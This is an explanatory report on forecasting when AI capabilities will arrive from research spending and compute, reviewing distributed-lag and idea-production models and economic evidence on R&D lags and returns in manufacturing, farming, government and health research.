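# Forecasting AI capability arrivals from research inputs and their lags

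## What does it mean to forecast a capability from research inputs?

Input-based forecasting means predicting when a technology will reach a given level of performance based on the resources that go into research on it. Economists developed the tools for industries such as farming, medicine and computer hardware, which had records of both research effort and results. Researchers now apply these tools to artificial intelligence to estimate how much capability a laboratory gets for its money and how long that capability takes to arrive.

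The usual alternative to forecasting from inputs is trend extrapolation, which extends the trend in past performance and works until that trend changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the break in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have dated every later milestone too late. A forecaster who starts from inputs hopes to anticipate such a break, because research spending should change before results do. But spending figures can miss a change of method, and Epoch AI notes that the 2024 break roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

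### From a budget to a released model

A research input is anything countable that a laboratory uses for research. In AI the main inputs are money, researchers and compute, which is the processing done by specialised chips, measured in operations. Money comes first because it pays for the other two. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Compute arrives later than the money because someone has to build the data centre. An input's lead time is the delay between ordering it and being able to use it.

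Researchers then use most of the compute for work other than training released models. They run experiments at various scales to test ideas, generate synthetic data and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, another Chinese company. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

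Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. Experiment compute is the computation a laboratory uses to test ideas. Experiments yield better methods, which a laboratory combines with a large training run to produce a model.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two stages of the final run from inside Anthropic. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers can use its prediction error, the "loss", to forecast how strong it will be at the end of that stage. In reinforcement learning, the model then learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The company can release it only after both stages.

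Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 top-end Nvidia chips, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, so it spent the money for preparatory experiments at least nine months before customers could use the result, and probably spent some of it much earlier. No single lag between spending and release applies in a case like this, because the company spent money on one model at many different dates.

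According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems, so the output of AI research also becomes one of its inputs.

### When the effect arrives

A capability arrival is the date on which the best available AI system first passes a stated level on a stated measure. The measure could be the Epoch Capabilities Index or the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. "The first model with a one-month time horizon" describes an arrival, but "human-level AI" does not until someone specifies the measure and the level.

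Economists describe the delay between an input and its effects with a distributed lag, a set of weights for how much of the effect appears after one year, after two years and so on. Output in a given year is then a weighted sum of past inputs:

Y(t) = a + b × [ w₁X(t−1) + w₂X(t−2) + w₃X(t−3) + … ]

Y(t) is the output in year t, for instance the index points that a laboratory's best model gains that year. X(t−1) is the input one year earlier, and X(t−2) is the input two years earlier. Both are amounts per year. The constant a is the output without any of this spending. The weights w₁, w₂, w₃ add up to one, and b is the total effect of one unit of input over all the lags. The mean lag is the average delay under those weights: 1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ + 3 × w₃, and so on.

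A hypothetical laboratory's best model is at 150 points at the end of 2027 and gains ten points a year on the ordinary budget. In 2027 the laboratory also spends an extra $100 million once, which eventually adds ten points. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for lags of one, two and three years, the extra money adds two points in 2028, five in 2029 and three in 2030. The mean lag is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1 years.

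| End of year | Extra points gained in the year | Index without the extra money | Index with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 2028 | 2 | 160 | 162 |
| 2029 | 5 | 170 | 177 |
| 2030 | 3 | 180 | 190 |
| 2031 | 0 | 190 | 200 |

If the points accrue evenly within each year, the $100 million brings the 160-point level forward by two months, the 180-point level by nine months and the 190-point level by a year. If the laboratory had kept the higher budget permanently, the extra gain would have been two points in 2028, seven in 2029 and ten in every year from 2030.

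The weights were given here, but with real data an economist has to estimate them. This is hard when budgets rise smoothly, because spending in successive years moves together and a regression cannot easily separate the effect of each year. Economists usually deal with this by assuming a shape for the weights, such as a decline by the same fraction every year or a smooth hump that ends after a fixed number of years. The estimates then depend partly on the assumed shape. If the economist picks the wrong final year, both the shape of the curve and the total effect can be wrong.

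### How much effect arrives

In the distributed lag above, the second $100 million adds as many points as the first. Research rarely works that way, so economists usually measure responses in percentages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. If output equals the input raised to the power 0.5, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the input multiplies output by about 1.4.

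Researchers also build on earlier findings, so economists add past research up into a knowledge stock and discount older work as it becomes obsolete. If a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year and researchers add 100 units a year, the stock settles at 1,000. If they then start adding 200 units a year, the stock reaches only 1,100 after a year. A large change in a research budget can therefore change the stock only slightly for quite a while.

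The standard account of how such a stock grows comes from the economist Charles Jones. In earlier growth models, a larger research effort meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction did not fit the record of the industrialised countries, and proposed a modified model that did. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write its core, the Jones law of motion, as:

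(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, for example the density of computer chips, and dA/dt is its rate of change, so the left-hand side is the technology's growth rate. I is research effort, measured in researchers, deflated dollars or compute. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale. λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how past progress affects further progress. When β is above zero, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last.

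Chips are the standard example of a positive β. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises work by Jones, Nick Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If the technology grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side must also be constant, so the growth of I^λ must cancel the shrinking of A^(−β). This means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology, so r is the technology's long-run growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. With r = 0.5, each doubling of effort eventually multiplies the technology by about 1.4, and with r = 2, it multiplies it by four.

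Research effort in this equation affects the technology's growth rate at once, but when the growth of effort speeds up or slows down, the technology's growth rate moves only gradually to its new long-run value. The equation implies that half the gap closes in roughly ln 2 ÷ (λ × g) years, where g is the continuous growth rate of effort. With λ = 1, that takes about 17 years if effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and less than eight months if effort triples every year. Leaving aside how long experiments and training runs take, a change in inputs should therefore show its effect much sooner in an industry that expands them as fast as AI does than in farming.

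Erdil and colleagues report that, in practice, the model may not fit a technology's history significantly better than λ = 0, which assumes that research effort made no difference, whichever available measure of inputs is used. They blame poor measures and short records more than the idea behind the model, but a forecaster who never makes this comparison may be extrapolating a trend and calling it an input-based forecast.

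### The same equations in AI

For AI, the A in the Jones law is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. In a simple version from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that triples the training compute of a run and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute.

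Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine these pieces to forecast arrival dates. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute with a constant elasticity, and that algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones law with experiment compute as the only input. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as experiment compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then the elasticity multiplied by the sum of training compute growth and r times experiment compute growth. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, horizon growth is a constant multiplied by compute growth. That constant can be found by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, without knowing the elasticity or r separately. Halving compute growth then halves the growth of the time horizon.

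They took the constant from OpenAI's record for 2018 to 2025 and applied it to the company's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays the arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029, on the old trend, to 2033. They call the scenario illustrative. It leaves out researchers, human or artificial, as a separate limit on progress. It also includes returns but no lag, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their theory ignores the delay there must be between obtaining compute and deploying a model. Replacing I in the Jones law with a weighted average of past inputs would add a lag.

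### How far ahead the inputs reach

Forecasting from research inputs is appealing because the spending comes before the results. If an input takes effect after exactly two years, a forecaster who knows every input up to today knows what will drive progress for the next two years. A longer lag would extend that period. Beyond it, the forecaster has to forecast the input itself, and the result can be no better than that guess.

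With a distributed lag, the share of relevant spending that a forecaster already knows falls in steps as the forecast year gets later. At the end of 2027, the forecaster of the invented laboratory knows all the spending that will matter for 2028. For 2029, known spending carries 80 per cent of the weight, because the other 20 per cent falls on money the laboratory has yet to spend. The known share is 30 per cent for 2030 and zero for 2031.

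Those figures hold for a flat budget. If the budget triples every year, as OpenAI's compute budget roughly did from 2025 to 2026, spending up to 2027 accounts for only half of the research effect in 2029 and about 8 per cent in 2030. When inputs grow fast, the forecast can't reach as far ahead, even if the lag stays the same, because later spending makes up more of the total.

Contracts can restore some of that range, since companies order compute years before they use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That figure is some evidence about future inputs, but Anthropic will also use compute to serve customers, and nobody outside the company knows how it will divide the total. Beyond the contracts, forecasters have only projections. Whitfill and colleagues' 2033 date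 depends on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030 and, after that, on the assumption that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

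## How long does research take to pay off in other industries?

The lag between research and its payoff limits how far ahead we can forecast from research spending. Economists have estimated this lag for manufacturing firms, farms and government laboratories, and their estimates range from less than a year to about 25 years. Some estimates measure the time until a patent application, some until the first sale, and others until a rise in productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, land, machinery and other inputs.

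### From spending to a patent

Patents carry dates and owners' names, so economists can match them to company budgets more easily than any other result of research. But they are a crude measure. Griliches (1990) points out in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* that many patents cover minor improvements of little economic value, some are extremely valuable, and economists rarely know which are which.

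*Patents and R&D at the Firm Level* (Pakes and Griliches, 1980) compares the patents of 121 large American corporations over 1968–1975 with their spending on research and development (R&D). Differences in spending accounted for at least 80 per cent of the variation in patents between firms, but only 20 to 30 per cent of the variation within a firm from year to year. Only the year-to-year relationship can reveal a lag, because comparing big spenders with small ones doesn't show how long after the spending the patents came.

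Pakes and Griliches put no restriction on the shape of the lag weights. Only the first and last weights were clearly different from zero, the last being the weight on spending five years earlier. A laboratory's patents are unlikely to depend on its newest budget and a five-year-old one but on nothing in between. Pakes and Griliches concluded that patenting responds quickly to spending and that old research also has a small effect for many years. The weight on the oldest year in the regression had absorbed the effect of all earlier spending.

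Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1983), in *Patents and R&D*, studied 738 firms, which together did 95 per cent of the R&D in American manufacturing. Most of the effect of R&D spending on patent applications came in the first year or two. But spending records for most of the firms began in 1972, and the three economists warned that they could not detect delays longer than about four years. Their 1984 paper, *Is There a Lag?*, extended the data to 1979 for 642 firms. The table gives the elasticity of patent applications with respect to each year's R&D spending.

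| Year of the R&D spending | Ignoring permanent differences between firms | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Same year as the application | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| One year before | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Two years before | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Three years before | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 0.66 | 0.29 |

The weight was again concentrated on the newest and oldest years of spending in estimates that ignored permanent differences between firms. Allowing for those differences almost eliminated the weight on the oldest year, and only same-year spending had a clear effect.

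The lag between R&D and patents is hard to estimate because firms that spend heavily on R&D tend to keep doing so. The correlation between a firm's R&D spending in one year and its spending seven years earlier was about 0.95, so a firm that spent heavily in 1979 had almost certainly spent heavily in 1972, and probably in 1962 as well. If its 1979 patents owe a good deal to research from 1962, but the data don't go back that far, the effect shows up in the weight on the oldest year in the data, whose spending is the closest match. An economist can add a separate term for each firm's permanent tendency to patent, but that term also absorbs the effect of the old research, because a long history of heavy spending looks the same in the data as a tendency to patent a lot.

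Hall and colleagues estimated how patents respond to past research spending at 346 firms, using spending data back to 1970. With three lags in the regression, the elasticity for the last one was 0.36. With five lags, the third fell to 0.06, and the fourth and fifth were 0.16 and 0.17. With seven lags, the estimates no longer bunched at the longest lags but became erratic, going from 0.34 for same-year spending to −0.30 for the year before. They tentatively concluded that spending more than seven years old has no substantial effect on patents. They had at most ten years of data, so this conclusion deserves less trust than their finding that recent spending matters.

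A longer record would not solve every problem, because firms often file patents early in a project. The economist Paul Stoneman argued that most of the spending on an invention comes after the application. Hall and colleagues found little evidence that past patents raise later R&D budgets, but they thought a milder version of his argument plausible. In that version, successful research leads to a patent application and a commitment of development money at about the same time. Development takes well over half of R&D spending in large industrial firms.

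A hypothetical firm spends $1 million a year on a problem for three years and solves it. In the fourth year it files a patent and spends $10 million developing the product. In annual data the patent coincides with the jump in spending, so a regression will give a lag of about zero, even though the money that produced the invention was spent one to three years earlier.

Later work did find a delay in the pharmaceutical industry. Wang and Hagedoorn (2014), in *The lag structure of the relationship between patenting and internal R&D revisited*, fitted two kinds of lag model to global industry data for 1986–2000 and found direct evidence that earlier R&D affects current patenting. A drug company still has to test a patented compound before it can sell it, so the lag between R&D and patenting covers only the first part of the time it takes to develop a medicine.

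### From spending to a product

Economists can avoid the problem of short records by asking firms about individual projects. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used two older sources of this kind, a dataset on the costs and timing of 49 innovations that had reached the market and a survey of about 36 firms with long R&D experience. They calculated the average time between spending an R&D dollar and starting to receive revenue from it. For the 49 innovations, the average was 1.2 years in electronics, 1.7 in chemicals and 2.4 in machinery. In the survey, it was 2.2 years for nondurable goods and 2.6 for durable goods.

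These figures are shorter than the life of a project because firms spend most of the money late. If a four-year project costs $1 million in each of its first two years and $4 million in each of its last two, and sales begin at the end, the average lag from spending to sales is 1.4 years, compared with four years if measured from the first dollar spent.

The estimates have errors in both directions. All 49 innovations were significant, and significant innovations tend to take longer. The stages of a project also overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. But the figures for the 49 innovations leave out money spent on failed projects, and including it would lengthen the lag.

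Once revenue starts, it fades as competitors copy or replace the idea. Pakes and Schankerman estimated how fast from patent renewals in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland in the 1930s. Owners had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent, and would pay only while it earned at least that much. Pakes and Schankerman used the share of patents that lapsed at each age to infer that revenue falls by about 25 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 18 to 36 per cent. At that rate, the average dollar of revenue arrives about four years after the first. Revenue takes one to two and a half years to start, so the mean lag for all revenue is five to six and a half years.

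### From spending to productivity: farming

Farm research has a very long record, unlike the samples of firms. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, summarise a study of public spending on American farm research and extension (advice to farmers) from 1890 to 2002. It related this spending to agricultural productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002. With almost 60 years of spending data before the first year of productivity data, the economists could test lags of up to 50 years.

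They assumed that the weights follow a gamma distribution, a smooth hump whose peak and width depend on two parameters, and chose the parameters that fit best. In their preferred version, the effect on productivity peaks 24 years after the spending and is mostly over by year 35. The timing of the peak is uncertain, since it moved to year 13 when they related productivity to research in plain amounts instead of logarithms. They kept the logarithmic version because it did better on statistical tests and better matched their expectations.

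Other work also supports a long lag. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* repeats part of the analysis with a different measure of productivity and finds a very similar lag distribution. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) used long-run American farm data to compare this model with those commonly used in studies of industry and economic growth. They rejected the common models and preferred a 50-year gamma distribution. All of this evidence comes from one sector in one country.

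According to Alston and colleagues, breeders often need five to ten years to develop a new crop variety, which involves crossing plants, testing the offspring and multiplying the seed. Genetically engineered varieties need several more years for regulatory approval. Farmers then take another five to ten years to adopt the variety, because each has to find out whether it suits the local soil and climate. Benefits peak 15 to 25 years after the first spending and can continue for ten years or longer.

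Hybrid corn took longer. In 1918 Donald Jones, at Connecticut's agricultural research station, proposed a practical way of producing hybrid seed, building on a decade of work by others. Farmers began planting it in the early 1930s, first in Iowa. Alston and colleagues count at least 20 years from the start of the applied research to significant planting, and 40 until adoption was complete.

New research also continues to use old research. Pioneer 2375, a wheat variety released in 1989, has 133 documented entries in its pedigree, and breeders had developed or discovered 31 of them before 1920.

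Studies of industrial research, by contrast, usually use a knowledge stock that counts new R&D at once and loses a fixed share each year, most often 15 per cent. At that rate, research has its greatest effect in the year the money is spent, less than half that effect after five years and less than a fifth after ten. Alston and colleagues call such models fundamentally implausible even for the most applied industrial research, because they leave no time to do the research or adopt its results.

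They are right about the first years, but project data from manufacturing show a wait of only a year or two, followed by a fast decline in revenue. The usual assumption is much less wrong for a firm's own earnings than for public farm research.

The same confusion between delay and decay arises with academic science. Alston and colleagues report that James Adams, in a 1990 study, estimated that the stock of basic research loses 9 to 13 per cent of its value a year, which would halve it in five to seven years. Other economists estimated a similar rate, 12 per cent, for industrial R&D. Adams's estimate measures how fast old science loses its effect, but a forecaster needs to know how long new science takes to have an effect.

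Private farm research also takes effect sooner than public farm research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's agriculture college (CALS) reported on a study of a 30-year period by its economist Jean-Paul Chavas and a colleague. Private research spending had a strong effect that peaked after five to ten years, while public spending did little at first and had its major effect after 15 to 25 years. Because the industry and the output are the same, the difference has to come from the research itself or from how farmers get it.

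### From a government budget to productivity

The effect of government research spending on a whole economy is hard to estimate because governments do not set research budgets at random. Congress may spend more when the economy is weak or when a technology already looks promising, and in either case productivity might have changed without the spending. Budgets also become public before agencies spend the money, so firms can react early. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) designed the study in *The Returns to Government R&D* to address these problems.

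They collected every R&D appropriation (a grant of money by Congress) for fiscal years 1947 to 2019 at five agencies that together account for about 90 per cent of federal R&D: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They then picked out the 257 large changes, defined as inflation-adjusted increases of at least 5 per cent in a year or cuts of at least 2.5 per cent.

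For each change, the researchers read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had acted. They excluded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for health research in the 2009 stimulus package. Congress made the rest for other reasons, such as the space race after Sputnik or President Nixon's "war on cancer".

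With these changes they estimated the effect on productivity at each distance in time, using a method called local projections. In simplified form, the equation is:

y(t+h) = c(h) + γ(h) × z(t) + controls + error

z(t) is the change in appropriations in quarter t, divided by the existing stock of government R&D. The outcome y(t+h) is, for example, productivity h quarters later, and γ(h) is the effect after h quarters. A separate regression estimates γ(h) for each h up to 15 years, using quarterly data for 1948–2021.

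The controls include past productivity, past R&D by government and business, and the stock prices of technology, manufacturing and health companies. Investors tend to notice a promising technology before it raises productivity, so stock prices help to separate the effect of R&D spending from that of the technology's promise.

The method lets economists measure lags without choosing a shape for the weights. Its estimates are imprecise at long horizons, though, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that the usual confidence bands there may be too narrow.

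Their results for nondefence research are below, all scaled to an increase in appropriations that eventually raises the stock of government R&D by one per cent.

| Outcome | Timing after the appropriation |
|---|---|
| Government R&D spending | Little change for 18 months, peak after about 6 years, reversal after 10 to 12 |
| Number of researchers | Up by as much as 0.5 per cent in years 3 to 8 |
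| New books on technology | Up in years 3 to 8 |
| Stock of government R&D | Peak in years 8 to 10 |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | Up from year 7 or 8, by more than 1 per cent after about 10 years |
| Patents granted, weighted by their value to investors | Up by as much as 2 per cent in years 7 to 13 |
| Business productivity | No clear change for several years, significantly higher from year 8, up about 0.2 per cent by year 15 |

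Some of this delay has nothing to do with research. Spending peaks six years after Congress votes the money, so a lag measured from the spending would be several years shorter. Training students adds to the delay. In *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, a summary for general readers, Fieldhouse and Mertens explain that a professor has to win a grant, recruit a student and see the student through to a degree, which takes about seven or eight years.

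They also found that state and local governments build more schools, roads and other infrastructure after a nondefence increase, so part of the late gain in productivity may come from construction.

The result is much the same when the analysis includes all the appropriation changes, whatever Congress's motives for them. Leaving out NASA, which had some of the largest changes, gives a similar rise in productivity that comes somewhat sooner, but the estimate is less precise.

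Defence research gave no lasting rise in productivity within 15 years. The main specification showed a gain between years two and eight, but it was not statistically significant with only basic controls. Secrecy may keep military technology from spreading, or the technology may spread too slowly for the effect to appear within 15 years. The window is also too short to show when the gains from nondefence research end, because productivity was still higher at year 15.

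In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens used such estimates to project that if Congress fully funded the research increases authorised by the CHIPS and Science Act, American productivity would begin to rise within a few years and would be 0.2 to 0.4 per cent higher after seven years or more.

### Why the lags differ

| Industry | Input | Output | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
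| US manufacturing, 121 large firms | Company R&D | Patent applications | Quick effect, plus a small lasting one | Regression with free weights (Pakes and Griliches) |
| US manufacturing, 642 firms | Company R&D | Patent applications | Mostly the same year | Regression allowing for permanent differences between firms (Hall and colleagues) |
| Chemicals, machinery, electronics | Project R&D | First revenue | 1.2 to 2.4 years on average | Records of 49 innovations (Pakes and Schankerman) |
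| Durable and nondurable goods | Company R&D | First revenue | 2.2 to 2.6 years on average | Survey of about 36 firms (Pakes and Schankerman) |
| US farming | Private R&D | Productivity | Peak after 5 to 10 years | Estimates for a 30-year period (UW–Madison CALS) |
| US farming | Public research and extension | Productivity | Peak after 24 years, or 13 in another version | Gamma distribution, state data (Alston and colleagues) |
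| US government, nondefence | Appropriations | Patents granted | Years 7 to 13 | Local projections (Fieldhouse and Mertens) |
| US government, nondefence | Appropriations | Business productivity | Significant from year 8 to at least year 15 | Local projections (Fieldhouse and Mertens) |

The lag from research is longer for new products than for patents, and longest for productivity gains, mainly because each output requires further steps after the previous one. A firm has to develop a patented idea before it can sell it, and an industry's productivity rises only when enough users have adopted the product.

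The table compares different methods and different decades, and the patent studies may show short lags because their records are short, since ten years of data can't reveal a 24-year lag. But the project records and the survey measured timing directly, and they also give lags of one to three years for products. The government estimates, which use a single method on one set of budget changes, show the same order, with the number of researchers rising first, then patents, then productivity.

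The choice of output doesn't fully explain the differences in lag, because patents appear in the table with lags of both zero and seven years. The lags also start at different points, since a company's R&D figure records money already spent, while an appropriation commits money to be spent later. The patent counts differ too. Hall and colleagues counted applications, while the government estimates use granted patents, which come later. Griliches reports that of about 104,000 applications filed in the United States in 1980, the patent office had granted about 65,000 by the end of 1984 and granted a few more in later years.

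The lag also depends on the kind of research. Public agencies fund more basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product, so others then have to find a use for it. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that up to 32 cents of each extra nondefence dollar went to basic research, and that this increase lasted while development funding later fell back. Chavas's farm results also fit the explanation that basic research takes longer to pay off. Neither result isolates the effect of basic research, because public and private research also differ in who does the work and who is trying to sell the result.

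These comparisons suggest that the shorter lags are more relevant to AI. A capability can arrive before any customer uses the model, so its lag excludes the adoption years that make up much of the lag in farming. The closest match in the table is the one to three years between a firm's R&D spending and its first revenue, though that includes at least a few months of preparing for production and sale. A laboratory may also draw on basic research that others funded long before, and its own budget would not show that lag.

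Research lags can also change over time. Wheat breeders in Mexico used to grow one generation of plants a year. Alston and colleagues describe how Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, began growing two by moving seed between an irrigated coastal site and a cool highland one. The time to develop and release a new variety fell from about ten years to about five. A forecaster using the earlier lag would have expected the next varieties about five years too late.

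## What does more research buy in other industries, and do the returns fall?

Besides the lag, a forecaster needs to know how much each extra dollar or researcher adds. Economists measure this either as the elasticity of output with respect to the knowledge stock or as a rate of return, the extra output per year from one more dollar in the stock.

Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, surveyed half a century of such estimates. Most come from an equation for a firm's output:

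Y = A × L^a × C^b × K^γ

Y is output, L is labour, C is machinery and buildings, K is the firm's knowledge stock and A covers everything else. The exponent γ (gamma) is the elasticity, and the rate of return is γ × Y/K.

A hypothetical firm has output of $1 billion a year and an R&D budget of $60 million that grows by 5 per cent a year. If its stock of knowledge loses 15 per cent of its value each year, that stock is worth about $300 million. With an elasticity of output with respect to that stock of 0.08, one more dollar of knowledge adds 27 cents of output a year, a gross return of 27 per cent. Fifteen cents of that replaces knowledge that goes out of date, so the net return is 12 per cent.

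Elasticities in the survey run from 0.01 to 0.25 and centre on about 0.08, so doubling the knowledge stock raises output by about 6 per cent. Rates of return are mostly between 20 and 30 per cent, but some reach 75 per cent. The consultancy Frontier Economics pooled many studies, corrected for selection bias and got an average elasticity of 0.07. That implies British manufacturing earns a return of 19 per cent, which the consultancy considers a likely lower bound.

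These figures are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Comparing different firms gives higher estimates than following the same firms over time, and the over-time estimates are often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those estimates are hard to make because a firm's research budget changes little from year to year, which also made the lag hard to estimate.

The rate of return also depends directly on the assumed rate of obsolescence, although economists who tried rates from 8 to 25 per cent found little change in the elasticity. If the hypothetical firm's knowledge loses 25 per cent of its value a year, its stock is only $200 million, and the same elasticity gives a gross return of 40 per cent.

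A rate of return is also a poor measure of how fast a technology improves. Firms keep adding research projects until the return they expect from the next one is roughly their cost of capital, so the expected return should be similar in fast-moving and slow-moving industries. The returns economists measure afterwards vary a great deal because research is risky. Hall and colleagues warn in their survey that the return depends on what the firm, its competitors and the wider economy do, and is not a scientific constant.

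### What other firms and customers gain

The private return to research is what the firm paying for it earns. The social return also includes what everyone else gains, such as customers who pay less for a better product and rivals who copy the idea.

Edwin Mansfield and co-authors calculated private and social returns for 17 industrial innovations in a 1977 study that the survey describes. For the private return, they took the innovator's profits and subtracted its costs and the profits it would have earned on the products it replaced. For the social return, they added customers' savings and imitators' profits, then subtracted what other firms had spent on the same innovation. The median private return was about 25 per cent and the median social return about 56 per cent. A similar study of 20 innovations by Tewksbury and co-authors (1980) found medians of 27 and 99 per cent.

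Case studies like these tend to pick successes, which overstates the return on research as a whole. Statistical studies avoid this by including other firms' research in the equation for a firm's output, with more weight on firms that trade with it or patent in the same fields. The elasticity of output with respect to this outside research is usually between 0.05 and 0.09, about the same as for the firm's own research. The implied rates of return are much less certain, ranging from about zero to more than 100 per cent.

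David Coe and Elhanan Helpman estimated in 1995 that about a quarter of the benefit from research in the seven largest rich economies went to their trading partners. They weighted foreign research by import shares, but Wolfgang Keller later found significant foreign spillovers when he used random weights instead. Foreign research may well matter, but Coe and Helpman's results are poor evidence that its benefits spread through trade.

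The main consequence for forecasting is that one firm's budget is too narrow an input. Dividing a technology's progress by the leading firm's spending credits that firm with results that others paid for.

### An experiment in American health research

Most of the estimates above compare firms that chose their own budgets, so they may partly reflect promising fields attracting more money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) instead uses funding that depended partly on luck.

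At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds medical research, panels of scientists score grant applications and separate institutes pay for them. Each panel covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, while most institutes cover a disease or part of the body. An institute has to fund applications in order of their rank within their panels until its budget runs out. The last rank it can afford is called the payline.

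This rule separates an application's chance of funding from its quality, at least near the payline. Suppose the cancer institute's cell signalling and tumour physiology panels each have five applications close to the payline, with the same average score and rank. By chance alone, we would expect half of each group to be funded. If each grant is worth $2 million and the institute funds two from cell signalling and three from tumour physiology, cell signalling gets $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology $1 million more. Azoulay and colleagues call this difference windfall funding.

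They calculated the windfall for every combination of disease, scientific topic and year from 1980 to 2005, using the 25 applications on either side of each payline. These 14,085 research areas contained 153,076 grants. They then estimated how patents responded to the part of an area's total funding that the windfall explained, controlling for the scores and ranks of the applications near the payline.

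Two checks support the idea that the windfalls were random. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, and among funded grants near the payline, a better rank did not predict more publications or patents.

To find the patents, they traced each grant to the papers that acknowledged it and then to the patents that cited those papers, for any disease and after any length of time. This count could mislead because companies might have done the same research without the public money, so a second count also included patents citing papers on similar subjects, whoever had funded the work. If public money had only replaced private money, this wider count would not have risen.

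An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents, or one for every two or three grants, an elasticity of 0.44. The estimate of 2.7 is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4, so a true effect of zero is just inside the usual 95 per cent margin of error. A simpler regression that used all the variation in funding gave 3.6 patents with a smaller standard error, but that variation is less clearly random.

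The count also depends on how credit is divided. A patent cites 14 publications on average, and Azoulay and colleagues split the credit for each patent among all the research areas it drew on. When they gave each area full credit instead, the count of patents citing NIH-funded work rose from about 2.5 to 18 per $10 million. Full credit makes sense only if the patent needed every one of those areas, which is hard to believe.

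Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a study limited to that disease would have missed them.

Forty-three per cent of the grants led to a paper that a patent cited, but even after 20 years, fewer than 5 per cent had led to a paper cited in a patent for an approved drug. Forecasts of patents and drugs from the same budget would therefore differ greatly. A capability arrival is more like an approved drug than a patent, because it requires a working result at a stated level.

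### The falling productivity of research

The windfalls show what a little more money buys at one time, but not whether the same money buys as much 20 or 40 years later, which a long-range forecast depends on.

The question has a precise form in growth theory. The models that Jones criticised in 1995 imply that a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two parts:

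growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Older growth models imply that research productivity stays constant over time. Both the working paper and the 2020 published version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" report that it has fallen sharply in every case studied.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the budget could have hired, including the part spent on equipment. This method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided firms pay them less.

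For the whole American economy, research productivity is the growth of productivity in each decade divided by research effort, which is measured from national investment in research, software and other intellectual property. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Growth slowed by less than a factor of two, so most of the fall comes from the increase in research effort, which did not make growth any faster.

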